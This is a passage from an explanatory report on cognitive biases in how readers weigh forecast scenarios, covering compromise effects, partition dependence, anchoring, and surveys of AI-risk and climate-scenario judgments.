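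Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin (2023), in *Supporting Judgment in Predictive Analytics*, reviewed the research and described the value of scenarios to forecasters as mixed. Scenarios can lead people to underestimate uncertainty, but they can also make people more willing to accept a model's point forecast. The researchers also ran a new experiment that varied how optimistic or pessimistic the scenarios were, and how extreme, and its results generally supported both findings.

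Accepting the model's forecast is often sensible, since people frequently override good models and make the forecasts worse. The students at Bilkent would have done better to copy the program's forecasts. But adding scenarios to widen readers' view of the future may instead leave them more attached to the central number and less aware of how wrong it could be. A model's forecast differs from a middle scenario, but the two can play a similar role in a report, especially if the middle scenario is called "baseline".

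### When an opposite scenario makes each one more extreme

The evidence so far suggests that people shown several scenarios may neglect one of them. Seeing an opposite scenario can also make the remaining one seem more extreme, which psychologists call a contrast effect. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this effect in two experiments, one on product demand and one on a stock market index. Participants forecast what would follow if a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Some had seen only that scenario, while others had also seen its opposite.

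People who had seen both scenarios gave higher forecasts for the best case and lower ones for the worst case than people who had seen only one. They were also more confident in their forecasts. In principle, the second scenario should make no difference, because it describes a different possible world. If sales would fall to 80 units in a recession, they would fall to 80 whether or not the forecaster had also read about a boom.

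This is consistent with the phone and tablet experiment, where students had to combine everything they knew into one forecast and seem to have left one scenario out. In the contrast experiments, people forecast what would happen within a given scenario, so they could not leave it out. A reader of an AI report might picture the severe scenario as worse because a benign one appears beside it, and still give the severe one hardly any weight when deciding what to expect.

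A contrast effect can therefore make up for lost probability only if it is very large. In the invented example from the first section, the severe scenario had a loss of $200 billion and a probability of 15 percent, contributing $30 billion to the expected loss. A reader who lowers the probability to 5 percent would have to imagine a loss of $600 billion to reach the same figure. A future may also seem less believable as it becomes more extreme. If that happened to the scenarios at both ends, the middle one would seem more believable by comparison, but these experiments cannot show this because they used opposed pairs.

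### When people choose a strategy

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) provides the clearest evidence against the worry. Participants had to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery that would meet several objectives under great uncertainty. They all used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore a large and varied set of strategies, but the tool presented the future to some as scenarios and to others as forecasts.

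Both groups explored the strategies in similar ways, but the people with scenarios more often chose a robust strategy, meaning one that performed well across the whole range of uncertainty. This is the effect planners want scenarios to have, and Gong and colleagues attribute it largely to the greater attention these people paid to the worst-case futures.

The results may differ from Bilkent's because the tasks differed. Someone naming a single number has to pick one future or average several, while someone choosing a strategy can look for one that works in several futures. The Bilkent students also made production decisions, but these depended heavily on their forecasts. The two experiments differed in subject, materials and comparison group too, so the task is only a plausible explanation.

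Gong and colleagues compared scenarios with forecasts, not different ways of presenting the same scenarios. Their result is still relevant to the choice many institutions face, which is often between publishing three scenarios and publishing a single forecast. A set of scenarios might draw more attention to the worst case than a forecast would, even if readers are drawn to the middle one. The same set might draw more attention to the worst case if the scenarios had neutral names.

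Dividing the work could help if the problem comes from asking one person to combine opposed scenarios. Goodwin and colleagues suggest asking one group to work from the optimistic scenario and another from the pessimistic one before anyone makes a decision. They also propose appointing devil's advocates so that both scenarios are properly considered, but they did not test either idea.

### What remains untested about names

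Several of the writers Bradfield cites think scenario names deserve a lot of attention, since readers usually see the name first and form expectations from it. Bradfield found that they offered no empirical evidence for these reasons. Mandel says that a name should not imply any probability. Schoemaker argues that presenting a scenario as fact or as conjecture affects how credible people find it. The McKinsey article recommends short, catchy names such as "Groundhog Day" and "the long chill", and advises against the stock analysts' habit of calling scenarios "bull, bear, and base".

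The experiments do not fill this gap, because they compare people who saw different scenarios, or people who saw scenarios with people who saw none. They also do not isolate the effect of a scenario's position. To isolate it, researchers would have to keep one scenario unchanged and replace the others, so that it came in the middle for some readers and at the end for others.

At the end of the phone and tablet experiment, Goodwin and colleagues asked students to rate their agreement, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the statement that the scenarios were realistic. The average was 4.24 for the weak scenarios and 4.20 for the strong ones. The students had read pairs in which demand for the same product rose or fell in the same week, and most were apparently willing to call both futures realistic. They rated the scenarios together, so they may have found one more realistic than the other, but they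 seem to have used the word in its weaker sense, to mean feasible.

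## Experiments on middle options in choices and answer scales

To isolate the effect of a middle position, researchers have to keep one option the same and change the options around it. Marketing researchers have done this with products since the 1980s, and survey researchers have done something similar with answer choices.

### Two cameras, then a third

In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) asked students to choose a Minolta camera using pictures and descriptions from a store catalogue. One group of 106 chose between two models. Another group of 115 could also choose a third, much more expensive model.

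| Camera | Price | Share when two were offered | Share when three were offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-370 | $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
| Maxxum 3000i | $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
| Maxxum 7000i | $469.99 | – | 21% |

Adding the 7000i made the 3000i the middle option and broke its tie with the X-370. Among students who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, the 3000i's share rose from 50 to 72 percent (57 out of 57 + 22), an example of the compromise effect.

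The result conflicts with value maximization, the usual economic assumption that buyers assign each camera a value and choose the one with the highest. Under this assumption, a new camera can attract buyers, but it can't make someone who preferred the X-370 to the 3000i switch to the 3000i. The 3000i's share should therefore have stayed at 50 percent or fallen. It rose to 57 percent, although a seven-point rise could be chance in groups of this size.

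The stronger evidence is the change in the two cheaper cameras' relative shares, which is unlikely to be chance. People who will pay more for a better camera are the most likely to move up to an even better one, so the 7000i should have taken more buyers from the 3000i than from the X-370. Simonson and Tversky use the term "betweenness inequality" for the general principle that a new option at one end should take more buyers from the middle option than from the option at the other end. Another common assumption, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that a new option takes buyers from the others in proportion to their shares, as *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* (2004) explains. That would have left the two cheaper cameras with 39.5 percent each.

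Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, had already found the effect among 372 students choosing between other products. One test used five calculators, each with more functions than the last but also more likely to need repair. Students saw three neighbouring models at a time. The calculator with 16 functions got 26 percent of choices at the end of the set and 48 percent in the middle. Across five kinds of product, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, and nine of the 11 differences were statistically significant.

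The extra option affected choices even when nobody could have it. In a test with calculator batteries, students read about three, one of which was unavailable. Students chose the 12-hour battery 66 percent of the time when the unavailable battery made it the middle option, and 40 percent of the time when the unavailable battery made the other one the middle option.

### Why people choose the middle

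Simonson suggested that people who are unsure what they want look for a choice they can defend. The evidence for this is mixed. In a pilot study, the compromise effect was stronger among students who expected their class to evaluate their choices, but in the main experiment this expectation made almost no difference. When Simonson asked 100 other students how a class would react, they thought a middle choice less likely to attract criticism but no easier to justify. Some of them described people who always choose the middle as "wishy washy". But students who thought aloud while choosing often gave an option's middle position as their reason for picking it, with remarks such as "I'll take the middle alternative".

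Simonson and Tversky suggested that loss aversion, the tendency for losses to weigh more than equal gains, makes the middle option more attractive. In their account, buyers compare the options with one another and count each disadvantage more heavily than an equal advantage. Suppose, with invented scores, that three cameras rate 1, 2 and 3 for quality and 3, 2 and 1 for cheapness. A buyer compares each camera with the other two, adding one for every point of advantage and subtracting two for every point of disadvantage. The cheapest and highest-quality cameras each have three points of advantage and three of disadvantage, so each scores 3 − 6 = −3. The middle camera has two of each, so it scores 2 − 4 = −2 and wins. If advantages and disadvantages counted equally, all three would score zero.

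However, people sometimes avoid only one end of a range. When Simonson and Tversky offered students only the cheapest and the most expensive of three cassette players, the students split almost evenly between them. When they added the middle model, 9 percent chose the cheapest and 43 percent chose the most expensive. The students seem to have minded having the lowest quality much more than paying the highest price.

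A third explanation is that choosing the middle is sensible. Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer argued in 1997, according to *Extending Compromise Models*, that buyers often don't know how much quality they need but do know roughly how they compare with other people. They use the range on offer to work out what other people want, so someone with average needs can reasonably buy the middle model. This probably explains some real purchases, but it doesn't easily explain a second camera experiment, in which Simonson and Tversky first showed every student the same five cameras. The effect still appeared even though all the students knew the same range.

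### How well the effect holds up

*The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* (Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt, 2011) combined 83 comparisons from 13 studies. On average, an option gained share when adding another option made it the middle one, both relative to its original rival and in absolute terms. The effect did not differ significantly between undergraduates and other people.

*A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016), a larger analysis of 142 observations by the same researchers, also found that people choose middle options significantly more often than others, but the size of the effect varied greatly with the design of the experiment. The effect tended to be weaker when people weighed price against quality, when the products were not durable, and when researchers compared a pair of options with a set of three. It was stronger when the options differed in more ways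 and when researchers described them without numbers. Scenario sets usually use prose to describe futures that differ in many ways, so they would favour the effect if it applied to them at all.

The compromise effect can occur even when people spend real money. In *How durable are compromise effects?*, Vogt (2016) found it for durable goods with real brands, real payments and the option of buying nothing. In another experiment with binding purchases, Müller found a strong effect among buyers who cared most about quality but a weak, statistically insignificant one among those who cared most about price.

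A related finding, the attraction effect, has held up less well. In this effect, adding a clearly inferior option makes the option it resembles more popular. *The Limits of Attraction* (2016) reports failed attempts to replicate all five studies its authors knew of that had found the effect with realistic materials, including two by Simonson and Tversky. The compromise effect is separate and has broader evidence, but these failures are a reason not to rely heavily on any single product experiment.

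### How much television is normal?

Answer scales can influence what people believe as well as what they choose. Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985), in *Response Scales*, asked people how much television they watched each day. In one version, the answers ranged from half an hour or less to more than two and a half hours. In the other, they ranged from two and a half hours or less to more than four and a half. On the low scale, 16.2 percent reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5 percent on the high scale.

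Schwarz and Hippler (1990) explain in *Response alternatives* that people don't remember every evening they spent watching television, so they have to estimate. They assume the researcher knows something about the subject and chose the answer options accordingly. They therefore take the middle of the scale as typical and its ends as the extremes of the population. People who saw the high scale also gave higher estimates of other people's average viewing. Those who saw the low scale rated television as more important in their own lives, presumably because their answers seemed high on that scale.

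Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, put the television question to almost 6,000 people in 36 samples from several countries. The effect was about half a standard deviation, almost exactly the size of the original.

The people in these studies reported on themselves, whereas readers of a scenario set interpret what other people have written. One experiment in *Response scales as frames of reference* is closer to the readers' situation. Students judged someone else's television habits from that person's answer, and they too were likely to use the range of the scale to decide what the answer meant.

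The numbers on a scale can also change how people interpret its labels. Schwarz and Hippler describe a survey in which German adults rated their success in life on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34 percent chose 0 to 5. When it ran from −5 to +5, only 13 percent chose −5 to 0. People took "not at all successful" to mean an absence of success when it was paired with 0, but outright failure when it was paired with −5. Readers might likewise interpret a "moderate" scenario differently next to "stagnation" than next to "extinction".

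### What would make a middle scenario an anchor?

Anchoring, the pull of an early figure on later estimates, is a separate effect and often a larger one. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) asked students about 15 quantities, such as the height of Mount Everest. The students first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than a given number, which was clearly too large or too small, and then made their own estimates. Large numbers led to higher estimates than small ones. When Klein and colleagues repeated four of the questions, estimates from the high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, and the difference was significant in every sample.

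A middle scenario can act as an anchor only if it gives readers a figure, or something equally definite, before they make an estimate on the same scale. Their estimates must also move when that figure changes, even if the figure is uninformative. Suppose a middle scenario has four million jobs lost. Researchers could change this to five million for half the readers, leave the outer scenarios alone, and tell everyone they had drawn the middle figure at random. If the readers who saw five million still gave higher estimates, the middle scenario would be an anchor. Without the random draw, higher estimates might only mean that readers trusted the authors.

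Any scenario with a memorable figure could anchor readers, especially if they see it first, so anchoring doesn't favor the middle scenario in particular. In one expert survey on AI progress, the dispute about anchoring concerns the slow scenario.

### Choosing a camera and believing in a future

The compromise effect does not automatically apply to scenarios. A student who prefers the 3000i camera has not made a mistake, whereas a reader who gives a scenario a 60 percent probability is stating a belief, which can be more or less accurate.

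A middle camera also gives a buyer who is torn between price and quality some of each, but a middle scenario is no such compromise for a reader who is unsure which of two extremes will happen. Someone who thinks that AI will either stall or transform the economy, and that the two are equally likely, does not therefore expect something in between.

Loss aversion explains beliefs about scenarios poorly, because large disadvantages don't make a future less likely. Simonson's idea about defending a choice applies more easily. He points out that the middle option has the smallest maximum error when people don't know what others prefer. Similarly, an analyst who has to give a manager a single forecast could choose the middle scenario because it can't be wrong by the full width of the range. But the analyst may privately think an extreme quite likely. Asking for percentages would help show any difference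 between the forecast and the analyst's beliefs.

Some evidence suggests that people avoid the ends of a range even when a question has a right answer. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, asked people to forecast the total points in basketball games, starting from an expert's prediction. The last digit of each person's phone number determined how far they could move from that prediction. In one study, people with a limit of six points moved the full six in 44 percent of forecasts, while people with a limit of 15 moved at least six in 57 percent. In another, everyone saw the same row of numbers, but the limit determined which ones they could select. People with a limit of five points moved the full five 19 percent of the time, while people with a limit of 14 moved at least five 39 percent of the time.

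These participants knew that the limits were arbitrary and could earn money for accuracy, so they had no good reason to treat them as information. The experiments are the closest link here between the product research and beliefs. But Lewis and colleagues widened the range at both ends at once and asked for a single number, so the results don't show that people give too little probability to tail outcomes.

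Inference from the range on offer applies more directly to scenarios, because it is about belief from the start. It is also reasonable if authors choose their ranges sensibly. A reader who knows little about AI can learn something from which futures informed authors include and which they leave out. The inference can mislead when authors choose the outer scenarios for some other reason, such as to provoke discussion. The Dallas chart is an example. Wynne and Derr put little weight on its two outer lines, so a reader who took those lines as the limits of what they seriously expected would have misunderstood them.

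### Adding a scenario at one end

These mechanisms imply different results when authors add a scenario to a set. Suppose a set has only a gradual and a rapid scenario, and the authors add a runaway scenario in which AI advances even faster. The rapid scenario is now in the middle, as the 3000i was.

| Mechanism | What readers should do after the addition | If they know that the authors chose the added scenario at random |
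|---|---|---|
| Compromise effect, if it applies to beliefs | Favour the rapid scenario over the gradual one | The shift remains |
| Avoiding the ends of a range | Become more willing to predict rapid progress, which is no longer at the limit | The shift remains |
| Inference from the range | Expect faster progress in general and take the runaway scenario more seriously | The shift disappears |
| Anchoring | Move their estimates towards the runaway scenario's figures, if they read it before estimating | The shift remains |

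All four mechanisms would shift estimates towards faster progress, and partition dependence could add to the shift because the list now has another fast category. An experiment that only added the scenario could therefore show that the range matters without showing why. Telling some readers that the added scenario was picked at random would test for inference. Asking some readers for their estimates before they reached the runaway scenario, and others afterward, would help test for anchoring.

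Authors could use the same shift to make a severe scenario more acceptable by adding a worse one. In nine studies with 9,671 participants, *Seemingly More Extreme* found that consumers chose objectively more extreme options from larger sets, because an option felt less extreme when the set contained others like it. If this also holds for beliefs, a severe AI scenario might seem more plausible with a worse one beside it. But readers would probably also infer that the authors took the worse scenario seriously, which would be wrong if the authors had added it only for effect.

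## How dividing up the possibilities changes the weight of extremes

When readers assign probabilities to a set of scenarios, they divide 100 percent among the futures listed. People who know little about a subject tend to start from equal shares and then adjust for what they know, usually by too little. Their answers therefore depend partly on how many futures are listed, an effect called partition dependence. It tends to inflate the probability of unlikely futures, because an equal share is too high for them. Listing a remote catastrophe beside two ordinary futures may lead readers to give it more weight than they otherwise would, which is the opposite of the usual worry about middle scenarios.

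### The hottest day of the week

*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) reports replications of several experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003. In one, some people judged the probability that Sunday "will be hotter than every other day next week", while others judged the probability that "the hottest day of the week will be Sunday". The two questions mean the same thing, and someone who knows nothing about the weather should answer one in seven to both. But the first wording suggests two possibilities (Sunday is hotter or it isn't), while the second suggests seven, one for each day.

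The wording affected the answers to this and similar questions. With the second kind of wording, 49 percent of answers were exactly the equal share for the longer list, such as one in seven. With the first kind, 19 percent of answers were exactly that share, and another 19 percent were exactly one half.

Fox and Rottenstreich tested whether the longer list simply makes people give lower numbers. They used an event that covered more than half of the longer list, so that equal shares would add up to more than one half. This time the list wording produced higher answers, averaging 72 percent compared with 61 percent.

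Equal shares also influenced people's estimates when they had better information to use. In another experiment, participants read part of a job candidate's recommendation letter and judged the candidate's chances. The median answer was 40 percent among the 32 people whose question suggested two outcomes and 23 percent among the 41 whose question suggested a longer list.

When Ding and Feldman repeated these experiments with 603 Americans, most of the effects on judged probability reappeared, though they were weaker. In 2003, 23 percent of people took a risky bet when its wording suggested two outcomes, compared with 11 percent when it suggested more, but the new study found no consistent support for this effect on decisions. Partition dependence may therefore change the percentages readers write down more than it changes what they do.

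Fox and Clemen reported five studies of partition dependence in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but it also appeared among top experts in decision analysis, whose profession involves asking other people for probabilities.

Fox and Clemen connect their results with older research on fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. When researchers removed some branches from a tree, people moved too little of the missing probability to the catch-all branch for other causes. Earlier explanations were that listed causes come to mind more easily, that the categories were ambiguous, or that people responded to what the researcher seemed to want. The last explanation resembles the way people draw conclusions from an answer scale. Fox and Clemen argue that none of these explanations fully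 accounts for partition dependence. These results suggest that a future missing from a scenario set will get too little weight, even if the set ends with "something else".

### Equal shares as a formula

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, by Clemen and Ulu (2008), presents a model of such judgments. It treats a judged probability as a weighted combination of an equal share and the person's own support for the event. In a simple version, with n futures on the list and a weight w on equal shares:

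judged probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × own estimate

Suppose w is 40 percent and a reader privately gives a severe scenario a 5 percent chance. If it is one of three scenarios, its equal share is 33.3 percent, and the reader's answer is 0.4 × 33.3 + 0.6 × 5, or about 16 percent. If the severe scenario is split into two versions, making four scenarios, each version's equal share is 25 percent, and the reader's answers for the two add up to 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 5, or 23 percent.

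| Scenarios on the list | Equal share of the severe future | Judged probability of the severe future |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, middle, severe | 33% | 16% |
| Mild, two middle versions, severe | 25% | 13% |
| Mild, middle, two severe versions | 50% | 23% |
| Severe, not severe | 50% | 23% |

The reader's own estimate is 5 percent in every row. The last row shows that asking about a catastrophe by itself doesn't avoid the problem, because a yes-or-no question has two answers, and an equal share for each is one half.

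The 40 percent weight is only an illustration, but the job candidate experiment gives a rough idea of how large the weight can be. The two median answers differed by 17 percentage points. If both groups had the same private estimate and the same weight w, the formula makes this difference equal to w × (1/2 − 1/n). The part in brackets is always less than 1/2, so w must be more than 34 percent. This calculation treats the two medians as if they came from one typical person, and Ding and Feldman's weaker effects suggest a lower weight. Readers who know a lot about AI should also have a lower weight. Even with a weight of 10 percent, a reader whose own estimate is 5 percent would give the severe scenario in a set of three about 8 percent.

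Probabilities of 25, 70 and 5 percent on the mild, middle and severe scenarios gave an expected loss of $17 billion, using the invented losses from the first section. If those probabilities are averaged with an equal split among the three scenarios, with 40 percent of the weight on the equal split, they become about 28, 55 and 16 percent, and the expected loss rises to about $38 billion. Most of the 15 points that the middle scenario loses go to the severe one.

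The same pull towards equal shares lowers the weight of an extreme future that a reader considers likely. appliedAI Institute gave a probability of 5 percent to a plateau, 50 percent to its middle projection and 45 percent to accelerated progress. A reader who privately agreed, but gave equal shares a weight of 40 percent, would answer about 16, 43 and 40 percent. The plateau would gain 11 points and accelerated progress would lose about five. Partition dependence raises the weight of any scenario that a reader thinks has less than an equal chance, which in AI isn't always the fast or frightening one.

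The shift can make readers more or less accurate, depending on their initial estimates. Someone who underestimated the chance of a catastrophe may end up closer to the truth after seeing it on a list, but only by luck, because the size of the shift depends on the number of scenarios, not on evidence about AI.

Researchers can use the formula to estimate how much of an answer comes from the list. Suppose one group sees three scenarios and gives the severe one 16.3 percent, while another sees the middle scenario split in two and gives the severe one 13 percent. The equal share falls by one twelfth, from 1/3 to 1/4, and the answer falls by 3.3 points, so w is 3.3 × 12, or about 40 percent. With that w, the formula gives an own estimate of about 5 percent for both groups. The groups would have to be large, because random differences between them could easily hide a gap of 3.3 points. Clemen and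 Ulu derive a correction method from a related property of their model and report preliminary evidence that it works.

Readers may still favor the middle scenario. Someone who gives the severe scenario 16 percent and the middle one 55 percent will name the middle one when asked what will happen. The same people can therefore seem to ignore the extremes when a survey asks for a single forecast, yet give one extreme three times their private estimate when it asks for percentages.

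### Taking a future apart

Splitting a future into parts can raise its judged probability for another reason. According to support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and a more detailed description reminds them of more ways the event could happen. In an invented example, someone gives "a disaster caused by AI" a 10 percent chance. Asked about its parts, the same person might give 6 percent to a disaster that begins in the power grid, 5 percent to one that begins in the financial system and 4 percent to any other kind. The parts add up to 15 percent, although together they describe the same event.

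This differs from the tendency to give each category an equal share, which depends on how many categories there are. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping three scenarios on the list and naming several causes inside the severe one. An equal share would still be one third, so a higher probability for the severe scenario would suggest that naming causes had reminded readers of ways it could happen. In real scenario sets the two effects are likely to occur together, especially when authors divide "AI goes badly" into misuse, accidents and loss of control.

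Breaking an outcome into pathways can also make it seem less likely if readers are told the probability of each one. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) examines this finding. One explanation was that a series of low figures makes the whole outcome seem unlikely. When Ingendahl and colleagues reanalyzed the original experiments, they found that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect. Some people may have misunderstood the figures, for example by failing to add the pathways together. An author who prints a small probability beside each route to a catastrophe would do well to print the total too.

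The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts are also prone to this inflation. In most of his research, which ran for almost 20 years, he asked experts to rate three possible outcomes of a political or economic event from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. One example in *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of his 2005 book of the same name, divides economic growth into below 1.75 percent, 1.75 to 3.25 percent and above 3.25 percent. After scenario exercises in which experts considered how various futures might come about, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes were inconsistent because they added up to more than one.

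Each story had probably made its own outcome easier to imagine without making the others harder. Suppose an expert ends up giving three scenarios 35, 65 and 20 percent, a total of 120. Dividing each by 1.2 gives 29, 54 and 17 percent. This brings the total back to 100 but doesn't undo the distortion if imagining the scenarios raised one probability more than the others. An expert who had privately given the severe scenario 5 percent beforehand would still be giving it 17. The training for a later forecasting tournament taught participants to imagine more futures and also warned them against probabilities that total more than 100 percent.

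### Implausible rivals

Adding weak alternatives can make the leading one seem stronger. Windschitl and Chambers demonstrated this in six experiments in *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment* (2004). In a lottery example, people imagined holding 39 tickets while one other person held 31. They felt more likely to win if two more people held two and three tickets, although this lowered their actual chance from about 56 percent to 52. The effect disappeared when these two held four and eight tickets, which made them more serious competitors.

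One possible explanation is that people compare the leading option with each rival separately, and beating a few weak rivals makes it look stronger overall. A set of AI scenarios might have the same effect if its outer scenarios seem absurd. A reader who finds neither abundance for all nor extinction credible may feel more confident in the line between them than if the chart had shown fewer lines. The extreme scenarios would then make the middle one more convincing even without a label such as "realistic".

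The formula for equal shares implies the reverse. Suppose a reader gives a mild scenario 30 percent and a middle scenario 70 percent, and is then shown an extinction scenario that they consider impossible. If the reader's judgment puts 40 percent weight on equal shares, the middle scenario's judged probability falls from 62 to 55 percent, and the extinction scenario gets 13 percent.

Both results could occur, because the experiments measured different things. Windschitl and Chambers reliably found their effect when people described their chances without numbers or placed bets, but not when they gave numerical probabilities. Time pressure made the effect larger. Someone skimming a report may therefore feel more strongly that the middle scenario will happen, although readers asked for percentages would give the extremes more weight. Researchers testing scenario sets need to ask both kinds of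 question, since readers rarely write down percentages before making a decision.

### One in 20 or one in 15 million

When a probability is very low, how people give their answers can matter far more than the number of scenarios. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, a person with a record of accurate short-term predictions, gave 1 percent. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public, whose median answers were 5 percent for extinction from any cause and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI.

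The institute then showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities and asked them to give their answers as "1 in X". The events included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answers fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The median for extinction from any cause had been 5 percent, or 1 in 20, so it became 750,000 times smaller. With eight billion people alive, that lowers the expected deaths from 400 million to about 530.

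The institute had changed two things at once, so the result doesn't show what the "1 in X" format does by itself. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) explains that people generally find a 5 percent chance less worrying than a 1 in 20 chance. If so, someone expressing the same level of worry would give a smaller probability in the "1 in X" form, and the institute's result went in that direction. But a difference in tone seems unlikely to account for a factor of 750,000.

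The examples probably mattered more. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes a further survey that left out the lowest of the examples. He says that several people then chose the lowest number still on the list. They might have been poor judges of small probabilities, or they might have chosen that number to mean "very unlikely". If many people did the latter, their answers are weak evidence of whether they think the probability is 1 in a million or 1 in 30 million.

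The same doubt applies to percentages, because people may use 1 or 2 percent as a convenient way to say "very unlikely". Karger recalls an interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, about the probability that AI will cause human extinction. By his account, she said she had to be an optimist, then gave her answer as "not zero" and maybe 15 percent.

It is unclear how much this affects specialists. In comments on the institute's announcement, one employee guessed that the format matters less for experts, most of whom already had considered views, and for superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the "1 in X" question on either group. He described an experiment in progress that asked about events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, so that researchers could check the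 answers. Early results suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate low probabilities, but the experiment had only a few hundred participants at that point.

The survey gives reason not to read too much into a severe scenario's exact percentage. It is weaker evidence about scenario sets, where readers mostly compare a few futures rather than judge a single remote one. But a change of format that can move an estimate from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million could still outweigh any effect of a scenario's name or position.

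### Five outcomes, and a gap of 69 years

Surveys of AI researchers have also produced different answers to similar questions. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different versions of questions in its 2023 survey, so large differences in answers between versions are unlikely to come from differences between the respondents.

For one question, researchers had to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the worst. Equal shares would put 20 percent on each. If a researcher's answer gave 40 percent weight to equal shares and the rest to their own estimate, an estimate of 1 percent for the worst outcome would become 8.6 percent. AI researchers know the subject and should rely on equal shares less than that, but even a 10 percent weight would turn 1 percent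 into almost 3 percent.

Answers to other questions suggest that the list of five outcomes did not create the researchers' concern. In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked some of them directly how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5 percent. Others were asked how likely this was to happen because people failed to control AI, and their median was 10 percent. The higher figure for one particular cause looks like the inflation that support theory predicts. It may also have come from chance, since different people answered each question and the median was close to the point where answers changed from 5 to 10 percent. The direct questions were also subject to partition dependence, because each had only two possible outcomes. A version of the original question with three outcomes instead of five would be a better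 test.

The largest difference was in dates. In 2023 the median researcher expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. An occupation seems to consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) cites the 69-year gap as evidence that a small change of wording can have a surprisingly large effect. Connacher Murphy of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that people can reasonably dispute whether the two questions are equivalent. For example, a researcher might think that a judge or a priest does more than a set of tasks.

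That objection doesn't apply to an earlier result. In the survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), some researchers gave the years by which they thought an event had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. Others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. Both groups were describing points on the same curve of cumulative probability over time, but the form of the question affected the answers for every prediction. The paper averages the two sets of answers, which avoids choosing between them but doesn't show which is closer to people's beliefs.

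Bouchard argues that researchers need to compare at least two versions of a question to tell how much the wording has influenced a survey. Murphy agreed that framing matters, but saw the extinction survey as an example of how low probabilities are especially hard to measure. In November 2025 he said that the institute was testing different framings with its panel of AI experts. Panel members had also predicted what share of the panel would describe AI progress by the end of 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid.

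## Climate scenarios: business as usual and middle of the road

Climate researchers have published scenario sets since the 1980s, usually without saying how likely each scenario is. Governments, banks and other scientists plan with these sets, so we have a long record of how real readers treat them. In the best-known mistake, people took the most extreme scenario as the expected one, so a label that implies likelihood may sometimes matter more than a scenario's position in the set. But the record has no control group, and the readers had other reasons for what they did.

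### Forty futures without a favourite

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. The authors sorted them into four families by whether the world became more global or more regional, and whether it put the economy or the environment first. Each family combined one option from each pair, so none lay in the middle. The authors treated the scenarios as "equally possible", gave no probabilities and included no "business as usual" scenario, the traditional name for one in which present trends continue.

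*Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios* (Schenk and Lensink, 2007) found that readers chose favourites anyway. In separate papers, some of the scenarios' authors described one family of scenarios as "dynamics as usual". A 2004 book, *How We Can Save the Planet*, used one of the highest-emission scenarios as business as usual. When the OECD was planning its next environmental outlook, policymakers from every member country except the Netherlands asked for a single reference scenario instead of a set like the IPCC's.

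Ian Castles and David Henderson attacked the scenarios as implausible, and *The Economist* took up the dispute. In several scenarios, income per person in poorer regions grew by more than 3 percent a year for a century, a rate that no country had sustained for half a century. Assigning probabilities to the scenarios would not have ended the argument, which was also about how to compare incomes in different currencies. But Schenk and Lensink think that Castles and Henderson would probably not have challenged the scenarios' plausibility if the most hopeful one had been labelled "extremely optimistic" about growth in poorer countries.

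Schenk and Lensink recommend verbal labels of this kind over numerical probabilities, which they say tend to draw readers' attention to the scenarios closest to present trends. The usual worry about middle scenarios is that their names have this effect.

### What the experts thought likely

Readers who get no probabilities may supply their own. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, describe users who treat every scenario as equally likely, users who pick out a few, and users who treat the highest and lowest as the limits of the possible range. They cite published research for these habits but do not measure how common each one is. The choice of how to weigh scenarios can be expensive when planning flood defences. These have to cope with rare events, so their design depends heavily on the highest sea-level projections, which can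 in turn depend on the highest emissions projections.

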